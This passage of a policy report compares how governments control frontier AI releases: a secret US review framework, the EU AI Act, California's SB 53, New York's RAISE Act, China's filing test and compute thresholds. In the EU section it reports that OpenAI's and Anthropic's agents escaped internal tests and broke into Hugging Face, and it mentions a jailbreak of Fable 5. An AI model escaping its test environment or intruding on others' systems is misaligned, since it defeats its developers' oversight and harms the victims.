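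OpenAI could have admitted a customer over officials' objections if they were only giving feedback, but not if each customer needed their approval. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to how the preview worked, because he was instructing the staff who had to run it, whereas in the announcement OpenAI also had to protect its relations with the White House.

The public does not know which office approved the names, what it looked for, or whether it turned anyone down. A software company that wanted early access had no way to find out how to qualify. Without a list of the partners, no one can check how many of them run critical infrastructure, and so whether they served the purpose in the order. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warn that a system without criteria or appeal lets the government choose which companies reach the market.

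### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with companies at a staff-level meeting. Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on meetings like this one.

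By their account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework leaves the last two terms vague, so a developer may not know whether its closed-source model is covered. The NSA's classified threshold may settle the matter in practice, although it covers only cyber capabilities and "national security risks" is broader.

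The sources also said that models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30 days, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

That last request affects both the quality of a review and its cost. Testers learn more from a nearly finished model, because later training can change a model's behavior and developers often add safeguards late. But such a model is also ready to sell, so each day of review delays revenue. A serious flaw found in the fourth week also leaves the developer little time to fix it before the planned launch.

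The framework does not cover open models, those with published weights. It also states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios. This exemption is a mistake on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, which makes a check before release most valuable for open models.

The exclusion of open models has a practical defence. Many of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to submit them to a voluntary American review. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the review "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. If Washington reviewed only American open models, it would slow them and leave their Chinese rivals alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised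 the Biden White House, argued instead that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies, since their closed American competitors face a review and they do not. Both arguments may be right, because any voluntary American review burdens the American companies that join it.

The White House kept to its decision not to publish the framework during the autumn. On 9 September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to companies. CBS News found the text still unpublished a day later. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments.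 As far as outsiders can tell, no official text had appeared by early December.

### Which later models went through a review

Outsiders depend on developers to disclose whether the government has examined a model, and the companies have disclosed different amounts.

Google was the most explicit, saying when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September that wider release would come only after testing with US government agencies and a small pool of trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. This closely resembles the sequence in the order. According to Business Today, Google ran the partner stage through its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access. It is unclear whether officials helped to select the organisations. Google released Argon in mid-October,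 as thezvi noted, so the partner stage lasted roughly two weeks, about the same as for GPT-5.6.

GPT-6 Astra also reached customers in stages in September, starting with organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. The known reasons for this were OpenAI's own. The company had slowed the release to add safety tests after it determined that the model could reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The government may have reviewed the model at the same time, since Astra was plainly more capable than the model that officials had held back in June, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

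Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are the least clear cases. Both probably went through some form of review, because the company had promised in the June settlement to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models. There is no public record of whether the NSA designated either model, how long officials had it, or what they concluded.

A customer planning around one of these launches could not tell whether the developer or the government had caused a delay. This matters because a developer can usually explain its own delay and estimate when it will end.

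### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI. The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October published by CNA. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

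In early November the centre was still formally a division of the Commerce Department, but its line of command had apparently changed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

It may have changed long before October. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. They run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the account is accurate, the people who requested the restriction also helped manage the testers whose work preceded the end of the restriction. This weakens the claim that the tests were an independent check on the request, though it does not show that anyone influenced the results.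 Without published reports, the centre cannot easily answer that suspicion.

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director. The last one resigned after a few months, and the administration dismissed his predecessor within days of hiring him.

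The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a separate body with a wider task. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and chief of staff Susie Wiles. Its charter, quoted in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), requires plans for responding to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches and recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers.

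The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the Force first met in the last week of October to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

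None of the tasks these accounts describe is the review of individual models. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed further dates with them. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim for an independent board committee to have reviewed their compliance, CNA reported. These dates concern how companies supervise themselves, and the question of when a developer may release a model is still left to the unpublished framework.

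### When the clock starts and what happens when it stops

A time limit makes a review predictable only if people know when it starts, who can extend it, and what happens if the reviewer does not finish in time. The order sets a maximum length for one stage but does not specify the rest.

| Stage | Time limit in the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on whether the model is covered | None | No formal designation known |
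| Government access before partners receive the model | Up to 30 days | Start date not public |
| Partners only | None | 13 days |
| General release | No step described | 9 July |

The 30 days count backwards from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to partners. The developer formally controls the timing, since it sets that date and decides when to hand over the model, but it needs the NSA's designation before the access period has a purpose, and the NSA has no deadline for deciding. A developer that asks late could near its planned date without an answer, and the order does not specify whether it should wait.

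The order contains no provision for an extension either. Participation is voluntary, so the government cannot lengthen the period without the developer's consent. It can ask, however, and developers saw in June what happened to a company that argued with such a request. Officials can also slow a release without a formal extension by taking their time over the joint choice of partners.

There is also no rule for what happens after the thirtieth day. The government does not have to approve the model, reject it or list its faults. The developer is legally free to release it, but receives no assurance that officials are satisfied. The order leaves the Commerce Department's export-control powers intact, and if officials used them a week later, the developer could not cite the completed review as a defence.

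The 30-day figure is a poor guide to how long the government is involved in a release, as GPT-5.6 shows. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down Fable 5 on 12 June. The government was therefore involved for at least 27 days, 13 of them publicly. Outsiders cannot tell when a 30-day period would have started if the framework had existed. The finished framework may answer some of these questions, but only the companies that have read it would know.

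### Review deadlines for new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and it works to published deadlines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA commits to finishing most reviews within a set time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that time is now counted from 60 days after the application arrives, once the FDA has checked that it is complete enough to review. The target is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments.

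The FDA can extend the target by three months if the company submits a major amendment. If the agency misses the date, approval is not automatic. If it finishes its review but is not satisfied, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. Applicants therefore know in advance the three things missing from the AI order, but not the verdict.

Deadlines may also make decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) found that after the 1992 law, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared the later safety record of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times.

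| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems. The true ratio for withdrawals could be close to 1, which would mean almost no difference, or well above 20.

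The study was observational, so the deadline may not have caused the problems. Difficult applications tend to use up the available time, and drugs with complicated evidence might have been less safe under any timetable. Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal that July, and Carpenter's team defended its finding in reply. In 2012, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Berndt and colleagues, however, had reported in 2005 that the share of new drugs eventually withdrawn for safety did not differ significantly between the periods before and after the 1992 law.

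These findings can all be true, since deadlines may have led to some rushed approvals without detectably raising the overall withdrawal rate. The evidence is good enough to take the risk of rushing seriously, but it does not show that the FDA would do better without deadlines.

The risk could be greater for AI models. Thirty days is a tenth of the FDA's standard review period, and testers start with less evidence than FDA reviewers, who receive the results of years of clinical trials. CAISI would also have to divide a small staff between several models if developers launched close together, as they did in the autumn of 2026. An FDA reviewer who runs short of time can refuse approval and give the reasons in writing. Under the order, officials who are still unsure on day 30 can let the release go ahead, ask the company informally to wait, or turn to export controls. A published deadline would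 be safer if officials could formally declare a review unfinished, state their reasons, and extend it for a limited period.

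## How published standards control releases: the EU, US states and China

Suppose a California company has almost finished a model called Heron. The company used 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Heron, earns $10 billion a year, and plans to sell access from its own servers without publishing the weights. In early tests, Heron finds unknown software flaws about as well as the models that the US government held back in June 2026. The company wants to know what it must do before launch and whether anyone can block the release.

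In the EU and in the US states with laws on frontier models, a company can read most of the requirements in advance and needs nobody's permission to launch. China also publishes its test, including the pass marks, but a company there cannot offer a model like Heron to the public until officials accept its filing.

### Preparing a release in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to the company, even though it is American, because it will offer Heron in Europe. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the law that the Act covers providers based outside the EU if they offer their models there. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is normally classed as one "with systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU, and Heron used 30 times that amount.

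The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the figure before the main training run, so this duty can arise before Heron exists. The company may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, though Heron's cyber skills would make that hard. Failing to notify would not help much, since *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification.

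Notification does not start a waiting period. The company can go on training and then launch without hearing from the Commission.

Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties for developers of models in this class. They must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties are very general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show compliance by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes.

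If Heron's developer signs, it can read the following sequence in the Code's safety and security chapter:

1. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, it completes a Safety and Security Framework. This describes how it will assess risks and at what levels of risk it will act.
2. It examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
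3. It tests the model and, with some exceptions, brings in independent outside evaluators.
4. It decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has promised not to launch.
5. By the day of launch, it gives the AI Office a Model Report, with a short extension available if it sends an interim version.

In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The AI Office receives the full document, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, or even read it, before customers start using Heron.

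The fourth step leaves the most room for judgement. The Code has each company define acceptable risk but sets no common level, so two developers could follow it and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The drafters could hardly have taken an agreed level from elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and lists decisions about accepting risk and deploying a model among the unsolved problems.

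Even the Code's rules on company organisation have needed interpretation. Under Measure 8.1, a developer must allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. More than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identified this measure as the part of its commitment most in need of clarification and provided a detailed checklist. Heron's developer could at least use the checklist, and a competitor could read it too.

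### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for Heron's developer would be $300 million. Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, so the company would not face 27 national regulators over them.

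The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would show what they tested. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for fines if a company refuses access, whereas CAISI has no comparable power.

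The Commission can also have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that it may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the general duties of providers
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The word "request" is misleading because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. Oddly, the text requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern before officials can request a safety improvement, but not before they can request a withdrawal, which is much harsher. The general EU principle of proportionality would restrain officials, and they would be unwise to order a recall on weak evidence. Heron's developer still cannot learn from Article 93 what finding would lead officials to take its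 model off the market.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows "interim measures", which include preventing a model from being made available. The Commission needs grounds of urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement before a full investigation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

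An interim measure is the closest European counterpart to Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and it could stop Heron on or before launch day. The main difference is that it requires an apparent breach of the law, so a model's danger is not enough by itself. This requirement gives a careful developer only limited protection, because the duty to reduce systemic risk is so broad that a serious flaw in the safeguards would itself suggest a breach. Article 5 sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that concern evaluations and the procedure for fines, so a company whose launch was blocked might argue that the legislature never granted such a strong power.

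The European rules specify more fully how a case can end. A provider can offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This resembles the settlement that Anthropic reached with Lutnick on 30 June. The implementing regulation also lists circumstances in which the Commission can reopen closed proceedings, including broken commitments, ineffective measures, misleading information, and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. The last is almost as open-ended as Lutnick's "should circumstances change", but a company can learn from the others what to avoid.

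### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

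The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon became the first test of the new powers. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. The requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models in use.

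The Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents as required, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A published duty to report can only give the regulator information that the company has, and Virkkunen added that the developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

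By 4 December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced a fine or restriction on any general-purpose model under these powers.

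It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the law does not cover an agent escaping from an internal test. A Commission official replied that officials would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escape as a failure of risk assessment, which would also bring it under the Act.

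The official's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale, but the lawyers' reading fits the wording of the exemption better. A developer reading the Act in June could reasonably have believed that its internal tests were exempt, and it will not know whether it was right until the Commission or a court decides. Until then, Heron's developer would be wise to assume that the Act applies to any test with a route to the internet.

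The European process has been slower than the American one. Officials in Washington demanded the removal of Fable 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive described a jailbreak. If the European Commission opens proceedings in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. This is partly because the Commission is examining past conduct and has not claimed that a model on sale poses an immediate danger. The AI Office may also lack capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks outside experts to advise the office on embedded evaluations of the most capable models, so the office's methods for using its evaluation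 power are still developing.

### California's SB 53

A California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published information about models, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harm. It did not endorse any particular bill.

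Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so all of them apply to Heron's developer. The developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Qualifying causes include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

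At or before launch, the company publishes a transparency report on Heron. The report includes basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes the risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. It does not send the report to anyone for approval.

After launch, the developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrower than the name suggests. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a Heron agent escaped from a test and copied another company's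 data without hurting anyone, the developer would have to decide whether the deception criterion applied.

SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, but gives no official the power to hold Heron back. If the company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model before launch, launching one without those tests breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

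Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give two reasons to doubt how much this achieves. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is one ten-thousandth of the annual revenue of Heron's developer. And it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The second problem may be the greater one, because companies write much of their frameworks in language that nobody can clearly break. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

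| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median | 18% |
| Lowest (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 | 54% |

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. SaferAI scored the companies against its own demanding criteria, and a low score does not prove that a company behaves carelessly. The study also predates SB 53's entry into force, which has since given companies a reason to rewrite their frameworks. They have no obvious reason to make them stricter, though, because a vague promise creates much less legal risk under SB 53 than a precise one.

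A developer can also change its promises, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when a company lowers its standard, but the law does not stop companies from doing so shortly before a launch.

### New York, Illinois and the auditing bills

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course to California's law. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that would have prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial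 Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In practice, the New York duties would add a shorter reporting deadline for Heron and a second authority for the company to deal with. If Heron launched in December 2026, the duties would not yet be in force, but they would apply to it a few weeks later if the company kept it on sale.

The earlier ban on unreasonable risk would have been stricter than the final text but no more predictable, because developers could have read the rule in advance and still not known whether their model broke it. The amended law gives developers clearer duties by requiring less of them.

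In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills under which developers would publish safety protocols and submit to annual third-party audits. Illinois's SB 315 is part of this line of legislation. An annual audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, which readers can't tell from the published document. But annual audits are poorly suited to fast release schedules. If an auditor visits in January and the company launches a model in March, the findings on that model may arrive ten months after the public starts using it.

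California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence if someone sued over injury or property damage. The bill would thus reward developers for meeting a published standard, whereas SB 53 penalises them for failing to. Certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, so the scheme's effectiveness would depend heavily on how strictly the attorney general supervised them.

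Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Neither bill, in these versions, would let the state stop Heron's launch.

### China's filing system

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so suppose that a Chinese company has built a model like Heron. Its regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC before it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The measures exempt a company that uses its model only internally.

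The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the file and then passes it to Beijing. The file contains a safety self-assessment, the rules staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

China's published test is much more specific than anything in the EU or US laws. A national standards committee issued it in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003, and its main requirements moved into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. The second group covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions,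 so that a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive topic.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by human reviewers | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by automated tools | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
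| Questions that the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A developer can work out its result before it files, because its model passes if it answers at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But the developer writes the questions, and reviewers have to judge whether an answer is acceptable. Easy questions and a lenient reviewer would give a mediocre model a high score, so the CAC has a good reason to run its own tests.

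The results of those further tests are hard to predict. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that CAC officials put their own questions to companies' models. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted its peers, guessed at what to adjust and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. This is a single account from before the national standard, but it is plausible under the rules, because passing the published test does not oblige the CAC to accept a filing, and the interim measures set no deadline for its decision on a generative AI service. China's separate filing system for recommendation algorithms does set a deadline, 30 working days from the receipt of complete documents.

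The CAC announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. It did not publish how many companies had failed or given up, or how long the successful ones had waited.

The system's numerical test also mostly covers what a model says, rather than the capabilities that worried Washington in June. A company could pass it with a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers. Some Chinese experts want more attention to such capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for testing dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds fixed in advance, where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse. The report comes from a programme led jointly by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the scientific panel that advises the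 EU on the AI Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### Disclosure laws and permission to launch

| Regime | Main steps before launch | Permission needed | Official power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification, risk assessment, Model Report under the Code | No | Yes, by requested or interim measures |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | No | None in the act |
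| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published framework and information on the model | No | None in the act |
| China | Security assessment, published test, filing | Yes | Yes, by refusing the filing or suspending the service |

Most of these regimes leave the launch decision to developers and rely on disclosure, checks and penalties to make them careful. Few governments elsewhere have well-developed controls either. The World Internet Conference's report on 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy frontier AI.

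SB 53 is gentler on developers than the suspension of Fable 5 because it contains no power of suspension, not because its standards are published. If California's legislature added that power with clear published conditions, a developer could have its model suspended there too, but it would know why. In China, the published test is more detailed than in any of the Western laws, but nobody can predict when a model will be approved.

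It is fairer to compare powers that serve the same purpose. Suppose that three days after Heron's launch, a customer finds a jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. In California, the company would consult its own framework and decide what to do. It would have to tell the state only if the jailbreak counted as a critical safety incident, which a jailbreak that had harmed no one probably would not. The company could lawfully keep Heron online even if the flaw were serious.

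In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to update its Model Report if the jailbreak undermined its reasons for launching. The AI Office could demand information or test Heron itself. If officials believed that serious damage was imminent and the company had neglected its duties, the Commission could order Heron off the European market at once. It would have to identify the apparent infringement in a formal decision, which the company could contest. In China, the CAC could order the company to correct the fault and suspend the service if it did not.

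Only the European and Chinese powers are comparable to what Washington did in June. Developers can read more in advance about the European power, but the Commission has never used it, so nobody yet knows how much evidence officials would require or how quickly they could act. The terms "urgency" and "prima facie" leave room for two mistakes. A regulator with a small staff might hesitate while attackers used the flaw, or it might act, as Lutnick did, on a report that outside experts later considered minor.

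## Compute as a control point: training thresholds and chip licences

Heron's developer could tell just from the number of operations used in training that the EU and California laws applied to its model. Governments can also control access to computing power before training begins. Training a model like Heron requires tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies design most of these chips and need licences to sell them to some countries.

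### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

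A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws. The model would face the EU's duties for systemic risk but not either state's rules for frontier models.

Officials can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. In practice, a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 70 days to train the model in the example. Officials who know how many chips a company has can use this method to check the figure it reports.

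### Where the thresholds came from

The American training threshold started as a stopgap. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Trump later rescinded, defined the models of concern by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous. They also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s.

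In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office, used 10²⁶ again in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS described training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and gave two main reasons. For a given design, models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and developers fix a compute budget before they start, so they know early whether a rule will apply. BIS did not set the threshold lower because companies had already stored models below 10²⁶ around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. It added that government experts expected models at 10²⁶ to make dangerous activities significantly easier, but it did not publish the evidence for this forecast.

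The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is close to most estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

### The same capability for less compute

A fixed threshold loosens over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is nearly a threefold gain each year. If it continues at exactly threefold, the compute needed to match two models falls as follows:

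| Years later | Example model (FLOP) | Heron (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 8.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

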